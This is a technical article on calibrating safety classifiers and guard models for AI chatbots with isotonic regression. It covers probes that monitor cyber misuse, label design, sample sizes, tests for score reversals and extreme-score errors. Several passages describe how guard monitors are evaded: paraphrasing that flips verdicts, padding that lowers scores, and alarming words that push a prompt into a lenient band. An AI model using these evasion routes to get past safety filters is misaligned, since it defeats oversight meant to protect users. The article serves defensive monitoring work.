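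A probe is a small classifier that reads a chatbot model's internal activations as the model processes text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters to detect misuse for hacking and compared it with general language models that rated each passage from 0 to 100 in whole numbers. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3, one of the general models, caught 72.7%. Whole-number ratings are difficult to use partly because they produce ties. Lowering the threshold by one step flags all the passages tied at that score, which can exceed the false-alarm limit, so the threshold stays higher and part of the allowance goes unused. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ties, because the probe also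 had specialised training.

A probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word), so an operator has to reduce thousands of scores to one. Alfano and colleagues take the highest score in each passage. The highest score tends to rise with the number of tokens, so a long harmless conversation can reach a score that a short harmless one rarely does. Each item in the calibration set should therefore be the unit the filter acts on. If the filter stops whole conversations, each conversation should be one item, with one score and one label.

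*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade that uses a probe's score alone when it is very high or very low, and sends the 8% of cases in between to a language model. This design needs scores that rank examples correctly at both extremes.

### Probabilities stated in words

Some services return only text, so an operator has to ask the model to state a probability. Models tend to answer in round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, a phishing study by Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), two prompted models used only 10 and 11 distinct values. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with the probability of the verdict word on nine safety datasets. When QwQ-32B answered without written reasoning, the verdict word's probability gave an average recall of 30.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Stated confidence gave 10.0%, and zero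 on five of the nine datasets. The two scores ranked items similarly overall, so Chegini and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarse stated values, which leave no suitable place for a strict threshold.

PAV makes coarse scores coarser. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, calibrated the stated confidence of eleven small models on two question-answering tasks. Isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct values from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one, while Platt scaling kept them all. However, the models' confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and each calibration set had only 200 questions, so the extra values that Platt scaling kept may be worth little. PAV returns a single value only when the calibration data show no sign that a higher score means a higher probability.

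A low ECE can hide this loss. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that isotonic regression cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.32 to 0.04 in one test, but a map that gives every input the same score can also have an ECE near zero. The loss matters when an operator sets a threshold. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), isotonic regression merged so many scores from one image classifier that a threshold set to allow at most 5% false alarms flagged only 2.5% of harmless training images. An operator using that threshold would miss harmful images that the filter could have caught within the 5% limit.

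### Verdicts after written reasoning

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the score is again the log-odds of the verdict word. By then the reasoning usually favours one verdict, so the score is extreme. The reasoning guard in the ResponseGuard paper lost most of its recall under a 1% false-alarm limit because almost all its scores were at 0 or 1. If 3% of harmless prompts score exactly 1, a threshold of 1 flags all of them, which is three times the limit, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

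Storing the log-odds would fix only the part of this problem that comes from rounding. Chegini and colleagues plotted scores on the log-odds scale and found that reasoning also put more safe items among the highest scores. In one example, the model's estimate of the probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. PAV can't repair these ranking errors. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it, although reasoning raised overall accuracy.

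*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found a similar gap, with recall of 44.8% for a small classification head and 10.1% for a reasoning guard. The evidence from the three studies is fairly narrow, because all of them used data or benchmarks from the GuardReasoner family of guards, and the ResponseGuard paper tested only one reasoning guard. Chegini and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they ran the same models with and without reasoning.

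An operator who wants to keep the reasoning can average the scores taken before and after it. Chegini and colleagues tried this for detecting false statements in answers. On one dataset of Covid questions, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the averaged score.

### What the label means

PAV estimates the probability of whatever the label records. If raters apply a written policy, a calibrated score of 0.7 means that they would judge 70% of prompts with that score to be violations, not that 70% would lead to injury or crime.

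The number of raters per prompt changes what the calibrated probability means. Suppose 60% of raters would call a certain kind of prompt harmful. With one rater per prompt, 60% of the labels are 1. With a majority vote of three, the share is $0.6^3+3(0.6^2)(0.4)=0.648$, and with 101 raters it is about 0.98. The operator should decide which of these probabilities the filter needs. Recording each prompt's share of "harmful" votes preserves the disagreement between raters, and PAV accepts fractions as labels. Its output then estimates the chance that a randomly chosen rater would call the prompt harmful.

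A label can also describe a future event. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to estimate, from the first few tokens of an answer, the probability that the full answer will be unsafe. The chatbot continues each opening 16 times, and the label is the share of continuations judged unsafe. An opening with a true risk of 1% has an 85% chance of producing no unsafe continuation in 16 tries, so its label is usually 0. Over many such openings the labels still average 1%, and PAV can use them as they are. If each share were converted to a yes-or-no label, the label would show only whether the risk is above some cutoff. The conversion would also add errors, since 3.6% of such decisions differed from those based on 128 continuations.

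A model called CalibEval provides the labels, so ProbGuard's probabilities are predictions of how CalibEval would label a response. The choice of judge greatly affects these probabilities. Huang and colleagues compared several judges with a dataset's own labels on 1,000 responses, about half of them labelled unsafe. CalibEval called 5.8% of the safe responses unsafe, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5. At those rates, GPT-5's labels would put the base rate at about 70%, and a map fitted to them would give much higher probabilities than one fitted to CalibEval's. ProbGuard's low Brier scores, such as 0.014 on one dataset compared with 0.115 for the best competitor, measure agreement with CalibEval's labels, which the competing guards were not trained on.

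Dropping disputed items causes a different error. Alfano and colleagues also used a model as the judge. It worked through a chart of policy questions and labelled a passage only if every plausible path led to the same answer. They left the rest out of both training and testing. That is reasonable for training a probe, but live traffic includes the doubtful cases. Suppose that among 100 passages with similar scores, 10 are clearly harmful, 30 are clearly harmless and 60 are disputed. PAV fitted to the clear cases would return 10/40, or 25%, although the true share of harmful passages could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

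Labelling mistakes also distort the probabilities. If raters mark a share $\varepsilon_0$ of harmless items as harmful and a share $\varepsilon_1$ of harmful items as harmless, then a true probability $q$ becomes

$$q'=(1-\varepsilon_1)\,q+\varepsilon_0\,(1-q).$$

Labelling errors preserve the order of the risks as long as $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1<1$ and the error rates are the same at every score, but they narrow the range. With $\varepsilon_0=1\%$ and $\varepsilon_1=5\%$, a true risk of 0.1% appears as 1.1%, and a true risk of 100% appears as 95%. An operator who knows both error rates can recover the true risk by solving the equation for $q$.

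Wrong labels do much less harm in training than in calibration. When Na flipped 30% of LeanGuard's training labels at random, its average F1 score fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. The same noise in a calibration set would squeeze all probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, so it is worth paying for more careful labels there, from raters who can't see the classifier's score. Rechecking only the surprising labels, such as "harmless" on a very high score, would correct the mistakes that disagree with the classifier and leave those that agree with it.

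### Choosing the items

Calibration items must be separate from the classifier's training items. A classifier usually separates the examples it was trained on better than new ones, so PAV would learn a map that is too confident. The test items must also be separate from the calibration items, because PAV's calibration error on its own calibration set is always zero. Related items should stay in the same split, as Alfano and colleagues did with related conversations. If items were split at random, ten versions of one jailbreak prompt could land on both sides and make the results look better than they are. Changing the classifier or its prompt changes the scores, so the operator should settle both before collecting scores for calibration.

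The best source of items is the traffic the filter will handle. Alfano and colleagues found that their monitors had more difficulty with real deployment data than with conversations they had generated. Harmless items also vary by source. The probe threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in their main test set flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A calibration set of deliberately difficult harmless examples would therefore overstate the risk in everyday use.

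Random sampling from traffic finds few harmful items, so operators often label some kinds of prompts more heavily than others. They can correct for this by giving each item a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. PAV then uses the weighted share of harmful items in each block. Suppose an operator labels every prompt that users reported and one in a hundred of the rest, and finds the following at one score:

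| Source | Prompts in traffic | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| Not reported | 20,000 | 200 | 2 | 100 |

Without weights, the share of harmful prompts is 62/300, or 21%. With weights, it is $(60+200)/(100+20{,}000)$, or 1.3%. The weighted estimate is less stable, because each harmful prompt in the second row counts as 100. Finding one more would raise the estimate to 1.8%.

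Sampling by score alone is safer. If an operator labels every prompt above a cutoff score and one in a hundred below it, the share of harmful prompts at each score is still correct. The sampling weights then affect PAV only where a block includes scores on both sides of the cutoff, although the operator still needs them to compute overall error rates. Weighting cannot account for prompts that had no chance of selection, such as those an earlier filter rejected without recording them.

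### How many examples: the rule of 30

Brümmer and de Villiers use a rule of thumb from speaker recognition, named after George Doddington, that a reliable estimate of an error rate needs at least 30 errors. They apply it to both calibration and test sets, and ask for at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at every threshold of interest. If errors are independent, a count of 30 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{30}$, or 18% of its value, so the true rate lies within about 30% of the estimate nine times in ten. With only three errors, the standard error is 58% of the count.

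The number of items needed is 30 divided by the error rate:

| Error rate at the threshold | Items of that class needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 600 |
| 1% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 300,000 |

A filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate therefore needs about 30,000 harmless items and 600 harmful ones. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a random sample needs about 600,000 prompts to include 600 harmful ones.

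Finding the false alarms takes little labelling. Among 30,000 prompts from this traffic, the filter flags about 30 harmless ones and 28 harmful ones, so raters need to read only about 60. Almost all the other prompts are harmless, so the total number of harmless prompts is easy to estimate. Finding misses is much harder because, in the sample of 600,000, the 30 missed prompts are among nearly 599,000 that the filter passed, or about one in 20,000. An operator can label more of the prompts just below the threshold and weight them to correct for the oversampling, or add harmful examples from other sources, though these may not resemble the harmful prompts in live traffic.

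Published tests can fall short of this standard. Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but at their stricter setting it flagged only three (0.09%). Some of the language models they tested flagged none, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.12%.

The rule also assumes that errors are independent. Brümmer and de Villiers question this for recordings of the same speaker, and the same doubt applies to prompts from one user or one template. Thirty false alarms from one company's automated messages are closer to one error than to thirty, so it makes sense to count users or templates as well as prompts.

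Meeting the rule doesn't guarantee a useful filter. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that more calibration data can support a stricter threshold, but the threshold may still catch little harm and the data may not match deployment. The rule also applies only at the chosen threshold. Above it, false alarms are even rarer, so PAV has fewer harmless examples to keep it from overfitting.

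## Testing whether a higher score means a higher chance of harm

PAV returns a non-decreasing curve from any calibration set, whether or not the true risk rises with the score, so an operator has to test the monotonicity assumption separately.

### What the assumption requires

Let $q(s)$ be the chance that an item with score $s$ is harmful in a given stream of traffic. The assumption is that

$$q(s)\le q(t)\quad\text{whenever } s<t.$$

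The monotonicity assumption concerns the average risk at each score, so many harmless prompts may still score above harmful ones. Even a classifier that assigns random scores satisfies it, because its $q(s)$ is flat, and the area under its ROC curve is only 0.5. *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) therefore overstates the assumption when it describes isotonic calibration as equivalent, in the limit, to presuming an area of 1.

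Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that this condition holds exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, and also exactly when the true ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. (Machine-learning papers often call this shape convex.) $L(s)$ denotes the likelihood ratio at score $s$.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at score $s$ are $L(s)$ times a base-rate factor that is the same at every score, so $q$ rises with the score exactly when $L$ does. The slope of the true ROC curve at threshold $s$ is $L(s)$, just as the slope of a hull segment is its block's likelihood ratio. Scores decrease from left to right along the curve, so its slope falls in that direction exactly when $L$ rises with the score.

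The condition on $L$ doesn't involve the base rate, so an operator can test it on a calibration set with extra harmful items, as long as those items resemble the harmful items in live traffic. *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020) uses a version of the condition for neighbouring intervals of scores. The upper interval's share of all harmful items, divided by its share of all harmless ones, must be at least as large as the same ratio for the lower interval. An operator can test this version directly on data grouped into score bands.

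Whether a threshold is a sensible rule also depends on this assumption. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, show that thresholds on a score are optimal if and only if the resulting ROC curve is concave. If the curve isn't concave, then for at least one false-alarm rate, another rule based on the same score catches more harm.

### Why training encourages a rising curve but doesn't guarantee one

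Most safety classifiers learn by minimising average log loss on labelled examples. At the lowest possible log loss, a classifier's score for each prompt would equal the true chance of harm given the text, so a higher score would always mean a higher risk. Real training doesn't reach that minimum. Because the loss is an average, a reversal, where higher-scoring items are less likely to be harmful, also adds very little to it when few items are affected. For example, if a reversal adds 0.024 to the log loss of each of 200 items in a training set of 100,000, the average rises by about 0.00005, so training may not remove the reversal.

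A reversal can occur just because one class has more variable scores than the other. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, and scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for harmful prompts, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for harmless ones. The risk is 67% at a score of 2, peaks at 90% at a score of 4, and falls back to 67% at a score of 6, because harmful prompts thin out faster than harmless ones at high scores and are eventually outnumbered. If harmful scores varied more, the reversal would be at the bottom of the scale. Gneiting and Vogel note that with normal scores the ROC curve is concave only if the two standard deviations are equal.

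Guard models may give very high scores to harmless text because it contains certain phrases. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several guards a little at a time and tracked the probability of "unsafe". In a request about credit card details, that phrase largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could flip the decision. If live traffic contains many harmless prompts with such phrases, they could outnumber the harmful ones among the highest scores. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how many times likelier the text is under the label "unsafe" than under "safe". If the score were the exact ratio, a higher score would always mean a higher chance of harm, but this may not hold for an estimate.

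### What PAV does with a reversal

Suppose 80 of the 100 items in one score band are harmful, but only 60 of the 100 items in the next band up are. PAV pools the two bands and gives all 200 items a probability of 0.7. The output would be the same if each band had contained 70 harmful items, so the reversal can't be detected from the output alone.

Suppose the calibration set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items overall. The bands' likelihood ratios are then 80/20 = 4 and 60/40 = 1.5. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) calls these the unconstrained estimates. They are the slopes of two segments of the observed ROC curve, which form a dent because the slope rises from 1.5 to 4 as the threshold falls. PAV replaces both segments with a straight line of slope 140/60, or about 2.33.

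If the shares reflect the true risks, PAV's pooled value of 0.7 leads to wrong decisions at some thresholds. An operator who blocks above 0.75 should block the lower band but would let both bands through. An operator who blocks above 0.65 should allow the upper band but would block both.

The usual calibration checks will not detect this reversal, because 70% of the 200 items really are harmful and the ECE is zero. But after PAV, the scores no longer distinguish the two bands. Using PAV on test data to measure calibration doesn't help either, because it counts the loss from the reversal as weak ranking rather than poor calibration.

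### A test for reversals

The remedy is to compare PAV with a curve that is free to fall.

1. Sort the labelled items by score into bands of at least 100 and compute the share of harmful items in each. Plot these shares beside a PAV curve fitted to the same bands.
2. Divide the items into ten parts. Fit both curves on nine parts, compute their log loss on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set.
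3. Use a bootstrap to find out how often a truly rising curve would produce a reversal as large as the observed one.
4. Label new items in any bands that still look reversed.

Both curves need the same bands. If PAV used individual scores and the other curve used bands, a difference in log loss could come from the resolution instead of the order constraint. Bands with only harmful or only harmless items need smoothing before the second step to keep the log loss finite. Adding half a harmful and half a harmless item to every band is enough.

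In the 80/60 example, the log loss per item on the two bands is 0.611 with the pooled value and 0.587 with the separate values. Most of this 0.024 gain should remain on new data from the same source. If the true risks were equal, the separate values would do worse than the pooled one by about 0.0025 per item, because each is estimated from half as much data. If the two bands hold 2% of the test set, the gain averaged over the whole set is only 0.0005, which is easy to overlook, so the comparison should also cover the pooled blocks alone.

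The bootstrap treats the PAV curve as the truth and draws new random labels from its probabilities, leaving the scores unchanged. Each repetition refits both curves and records how much better the unconstrained one fits. After a thousand or more repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated gains at least as large as the real one. This accounts for looking at many bands at once. Two neighbouring bands of 100 items with the same true risk of 0.7 show some drop about 47% of the time. A drop of 20 points or more has a probability of about 0.0013, but the chance of at least one among the 19 neighbouring pairs in twenty such bands could be as high as 2.5%. With ten items per band, 8 harmful followed by 6 is very weak evidence of a real drop, because a drop at least that large happens by chance 23% of the time.

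Simulated labels are independent, but prompts from the same user or template are related, so an operator with grouped data should also resample whole groups, refit the curve each time, and look at the spread of the drop. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) show in *Causal Judge Evaluation* how much refitting can matter. They calibrated a cheap language-model judge of answer quality against a more expensive one and used it to estimate the average quality of several chatbots. Confidence intervals that treated the fitted curve as fixed contained the true value only 15–52% of the time, against a target of 95%. Intervals from a bootstrap that refitted the curve in each of 2,000 repetitions and corrected for bias did so 93–99% of the time.

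The test is most reliable on new labels, because the operator can choose the suspicious pair of bands before seeing those labels. The table shows roughly how many items each band needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in risk, with a 5% chance of finding a drop when the risks are equal.

| True risk, lower band then upper band | Items to label in each band |
|---|---|
| 80%, then 60% | 62 |
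| 70%, then 65% | 1,080 |
| 1%, then 0.5% | 3,700 |

Large reversals, where a higher score means a lower chance of harm, can be found with relatively few labels near the top of the scale if enough prompts score there. Finding reversals among low scores takes more labels than most operators will have.

### What published curves of guard models show

Several papers publish reliability diagrams for guard models, but the usual kind of diagram can't settle the question. Liu and colleagues plot the guard's confidence in its own verdict against how often the verdict is right. A confidence of 0.95 combines prompts with a harm score of 0.95 and prompts with a harm score of 0.05, so the many easy harmless prompts can hide a reversal among the high scores. Here is an invented example:

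| Harm score | Prompts | Harmful | Confidence in verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.95 | 990 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 30 | 0.85 | 170 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 80 | 0.85 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 60 | 0.95 | 60 |

The chance of harm falls from 80% to 60% at the highest scores. Yet the reliability diagram rises and lies almost on the diagonal, because verdicts with a confidence of 0.85 are right 83% of the time and those with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7%.

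The same reservation applies to ResponseGuard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that ResponseGuard's confidence tracks its accuracy across the range, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the chance of harm rises with the score. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) plots diagrams for six guards and discusses how far the curves lie from the diagonal, but not whether they rise throughout. Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for now, but no published study appears to have tested it directly on a guard model's scores.

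Reversals do occur in other fields. *HB-PVI* (2026), a study of software that recognises people's activities, predicted the chance that a certain update would make its model worse. The update did so only 13% of the time in the bin with the highest predictions, which averaged about 0.88. This was the lowest frequency of any bin for that update. The study plotted bins with as few as ten observations, so random variation may explain part of the reversal. But an operator who looked only at a PAV curve would not have seen it.

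### A rising curve that is wrong within groups

A map can pass every test above and still be badly wrong for particular languages, topics or text lengths. Suppose a classifier gives only low and high scores, and an operator finds the following harmful shares:

| Score | English | Other languages | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| High | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

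The risk rises with the score overall and in both groups, so there is no reversal. PAV estimates the risk at 3% for low scores and 80% for high scores, which is correct for the traffic as a whole. If the operator blocks above 50% and reviews above 10%, the filter blocks high-scoring prompts in other languages even though 60% of them are harmless. It also passes low-scoring prompts in those languages without review, even though 12% are harmful. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) describes the same problem in medical risk models, with an example in which a predicted risk of 0.8 is right on average but the true risk is 0.4 for men and 0.9 for women.

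Differences between groups can also cause a reversal in the overall curve. Suppose the risk rises from 80% in the lower score band to 90% in the upper band for English prompts, and from 40% to 50% for prompts in other languages. If the lower band is 90% English and the upper band is 10% English, the overall risk falls from 76% to 54%. An operator who finds a reversal should therefore check whether the mix of prompts changes at that point before concluding that the classifier's ranking is wrong.

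Checking by group works only for groups that someone has thought of. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a way to look for groups automatically. The method computes each item's error as the label minus the stated probability. It then trains a small network to place items with similar errors close together, and averages the errors among neighbours. A penalty keeps the network from isolating single items and fitting noise. The method was tested in a simulation with three clusters, where the stated probabilities were too low in one, too high in another and correct in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones.

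They then tested twelve language models on each of four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worse of the two regions they found (overconfident or underconfident) had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region held 41% of the test items on average. Isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often made it worse on items that had been well calibrated. This is to be expected, because a single map moves every item at a given score by the same amount.

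The stated probabilities in this study concerned exam answers and people's preferences between chatbot replies. It also used base models, partly because their confidence covers a wider range than that of models with further training. The results show that opposite errors can cancel on a large scale in language models, but not how often this happens in guards. The nearest evidence on guards is from Liu and colleagues, who split a set of jailbreak responses by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama-Guard2's ECE ranged from 5.8% on Qwen's responses to 39.4% on Zephyr's. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, and the comparison doesn't cover languages or harm categories.

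### Harmful items that score low

A disguised harmful prompt with a very low score usually doesn't violate the assumption. Suppose the 100,000 lowest-scoring prompts include 100 disguised harmful ones. The correct probability for that band is 0.1%, and PAV will return about that if the calibration set includes such prompts in the right proportion. The map is then accurate, but the filter still misses all 100. There would be a reversal only if the next band up were less than 0.1% harmful.

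Pinneri and Louizos measured how easily rewording changes a guard's score. They had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses, kept the paraphrases it judged equivalent, and counted the responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. This happened for between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently called unsafe, depending on the guard, and for fewer than 1% of those confidently called safe. Llama Guard 3, for example, gave a harm score of 0.74 to a statement that mentally disabled people should be shut away from society, but 0.13 to a politer version that recommended separation "for their own protection". Rewording can also raise the score of harmless text. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.02, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.59.

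The exact rates may be unreliable. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the judging model accepted were ones that people had rated as very similar. Precision passed 90% only under a strict confidence filter that discarded most true paraphrases. Some verdicts may therefore have changed because the paraphrase changed the meaning. Some guards also seem to have confidently called only a few responses unsafe, given rates such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

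*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) shows that adjusting a threshold does little to help guards detect disguised harm. The study tested guards on harmful robot instructions at three levels of explicitness, after resetting each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged one of 71 harmless instructions. Llama Guard 3 then flagged 98% of the most explicit harmful instructions, 84% of the middle level and 27% of the least explicit. At the least explicit level, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across guards, so the scores of harmful and harmless instructions overlapped, and calibration cannot remove that overlap.

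### Remedies and what they cost

If risks differ by group, the simplest remedy is to fit a separate PAV map for each, but every group then needs a full calibration set. If the rule of 30 requires 30,000 harmless and 600 harmful items, ten languages would need 300,000 and 6,000. Platt scaling within each group needs less data. In the two-language example, adjusting only the offset would fail, because the probability for other languages has to go down at high scores and up at low ones.

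The filter must also assign an item to a group before determining whether the item is harmful. This is easy when items are grouped by language or length, but harder when they are grouped by harm category, because a harmless prompt doesn't have one. An operator would have to sort all prompts by topic instead, for example into chemistry, medicine and hacking.

A two-stage score avoids splitting the data. Landesberg and Narayan first fit a smooth function that predicts the label from the judge's score and the length of the response. They then rank items by that prediction and run isotonic regression on the ranks. The final probability still has to rise with the prediction, but it no longer has to rise with the judge's score. On about 5,000 prompts answered by five chatbot configurations, adding length raised the share of chatbot pairs ranked in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%, but slightly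 increased the error in the estimated quality levels, from 0.022 to 0.026. Length helped because judges tend to favour long answers regardless of quality. Guard scores may also depend on length, particularly those from probes that take the highest score over all tokens.

This method needs labels across the range of both scores and lengths, and the first stage must make its predictions for items it wasn't fitted on. If the map discounts high scores on long texts, an attacker can also lower a prompt's estimated risk by padding it, a weakness that doesn't arise in judging quality.

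To check whether an existing map suits a new group, Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 items and testing whether the average of label minus prediction is zero. In their study, the test showed that the map overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful chatbot by 0.31. Because errors can cancel in the average, they suggest checking each tenth of the scores separately. For rare harms, the sample would have to come from the higher scores, because if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, 200 random prompts would probably include no harmful ones.

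Nearly isotonic regression allows reversals but charges for them. It minimises

$$\frac12\sum_i (y_i-p_i)^2+\lambda\sum_i \max(p_i-p_{i+1},\,0).$$

At $\lambda=0$, near-isotonic regression copies the labels, and at a large enough $\lambda$ it gives the PAV solution. If the two bands in the 80/60 example each count as one unit of 100 items, their values are $(80-\lambda)/100$ and $(60+\lambda)/100$. At $\lambda=5$ they are 0.75 and 0.65, and at $\lambda=10$ they meet at 0.7. The 2015 paper on near-isotonic ensembles computes the solutions for all values of $\lambda$ in time proportional to $n\log n$ and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit well with few blocks.

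In a simulation designed to break the assumption, with 1,000 items for fitting, the ensemble reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 with a reported ECE of 0.05, and isotonic regression reached 0.65 with a reported ECE of 0.35. Isotonic regression's high ECE is hard to attribute to the reversal alone, because PAV's blocks should still match the observed frequencies on average. Fitting the map on the classifier's own training items may have contributed. On 40 real datasets, the ensemble's advantage was smaller. Its ECE was significantly lower than isotonic regression's for naive Bayes, but not for logistic regression or support vector machines.

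Justifying a nearly isotonic map requires the same labels as confirming the reversal, from about 60 to several thousand per band. Even with a confirmed reversal, a falling curve is risky in a safety filter. If prompts with the highest scores get a lower probability of harm than those just below, an attacker can add alarming words to a blocked prompt to raise its score into the more lenient range. It is safer to keep the PAV map, send prompts in the reversed bands to reviewers, and retrain the classifier on the harmless ones they find.

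Retraining is also the only one of these remedies that helps much with disguised harm. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned guards to give paraphrases similar scores, without new human labels, and Llama Guard 3's average rate of changed verdicts fell from 45% to 25%. Retraining changes the scores, however, so the operator must refit the calibration map and repeat the test for reversals.

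## Extreme scores: what PAV does where examples run out

PAV gave a probability of exactly 0 to the two lowest-scoring prompts in the twelve-prompt example and exactly 1 to the two highest. Large calibration sets can produce the same result. Whenever the highest-scoring item is harmful, PAV gives a probability of 1 to that item and to any consecutive harmful items just below it. It also gives 0 to every harmless item that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful one. When harm is rare, the bottom block can contain thousands of prompts, while the top block may contain only two or three.

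### Certainty from a few labels

The log-likelihood ratios of the five blocks, from lowest to highest, are −∞, −0.69, 0, 0.69 and ∞. No base rate can offset an infinite ratio. If one prompt in a million is harmful, the base-rate term in Bayes' rule is −13.8, but infinity minus 13.8 is still infinity, so the top block's probability stays at 1.

A single harmless prompt given a probability of 1 of being harmful makes the average log loss infinite, however good the other predictions are. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, calibrated six kinds of classifier on nine public datasets. Plain isotonic regression had an infinite log loss in all 54 combinations, although its squared error was often close to that of the other methods. The test was harsh because they fitted the map on the classifier's own training items and averaged the loss over 100 random splits, so one wrong prediction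 with a probability of 0 or 1 in any split made the average infinite.

A busy filter also handles enough prompts to make such errors routine. If new prompts come from the same source as a calibration set with 30,000 harmless items, about one new harmless prompt in 30,000 will outscore all of them. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would get about 33 of these. PAV assigns a probability of 1 to any that score high enough to reach a top block of harmful items, so the filter will flag them however high the probability threshold is set.

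Scores outside the range of the calibration data also get these end values. Keeping the curve flat there avoids assuming a trend without data, but it extends the curve's least reliable values.

Even when the end value is finite, it can depend on one or two labels. Suppose a calibration set has 600 harmful and 30,000 harmless items, and the top block contains 20 of the harmful ones. The table shows how the result changes with the number of harmless items in that block, for traffic in which one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

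| Harmless items in the top block | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 100% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 33% |
| 3 | 333 | 25% |

### Why more data doesn't fix the end points

PAV's value for the highest-scoring item is the largest share of harmful items in any run of consecutive items, ordered by score, that ends with that item. Suppose the true risk near the top is 0.9. The highest-scoring item then has a 90% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, PAV returns 1, because the run containing only that item has a share of 1. Adding calibration data does not change that chance. If the item is harmless, PAV still returns the largest of many noisy shares, which tends to exceed the true risk.

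*Isotonic Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Babii and Kumar, 2019) proves that the isotonic estimate is inconsistent at the ends of the score range, meaning that its error doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate. In large samples the estimate is almost certain to be too low at the bottom and too high at the top. The proof assumes that the outcome at the end is still uncertain, so the problem disappears if the true risk there is 0 or 1. Statisticians have known about this for decades, and *M-estimators for Isotonic Regression* (2011) calls it the spiking problem. In a safety filter, overestimated risk at the top leads to overconfident blocking, and underestimated risk at the bottom lets harmful prompts pass without review.

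Babii and Kumar correct the estimate at the end point by using the curve's value a short distance inside the range. If that distance is proportional to $n^{-1/3}$, the error at the end shrinks as fast as it does in the middle. This suits their purpose, measuring the effect of policies that start at a cutoff, but not a filter for rare harm. With 30,000 items, scores expressed as ranks from 0 to 1, and a distance of exactly $n^{-1/3}$, the top 970 or so items would all get the same value. If one item in a thousand is harmful, the set has only about 30 harmful items, so that value could be no higher than about 3%, even for prompts that are almost certainly harmful.

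Guarantees about average error don't cover extreme scores either. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ECE of isotonic calibration on new data approaches zero as the calibration set grows, whatever the relation between score and harm. The proof limits the number of blocks. Each block's value is a fraction whose denominator is at most the block's size, so many different values require many large blocks, and 30,000 labels can produce only about 850 blocks. Platt scaling has no comparable guarantee. But the bound on isotonic calibration's ECE shrinks slowly, roughly halving for every 64-fold increase in data. ECE also weights each error by its share of traffic. If the top block covers one prompt in 10,000 and PAV outputs 1 where the true probability is 0.5, the error adds 0.00005 to the ECE.

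*Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) studies whether isotonic estimates converge to the true value for individual items. For that analysis, it defines a set of points that are at least a minimum distance from the ends of the range. This minimum shrinks as the training data grow.

### What parametric maps assume about the tail

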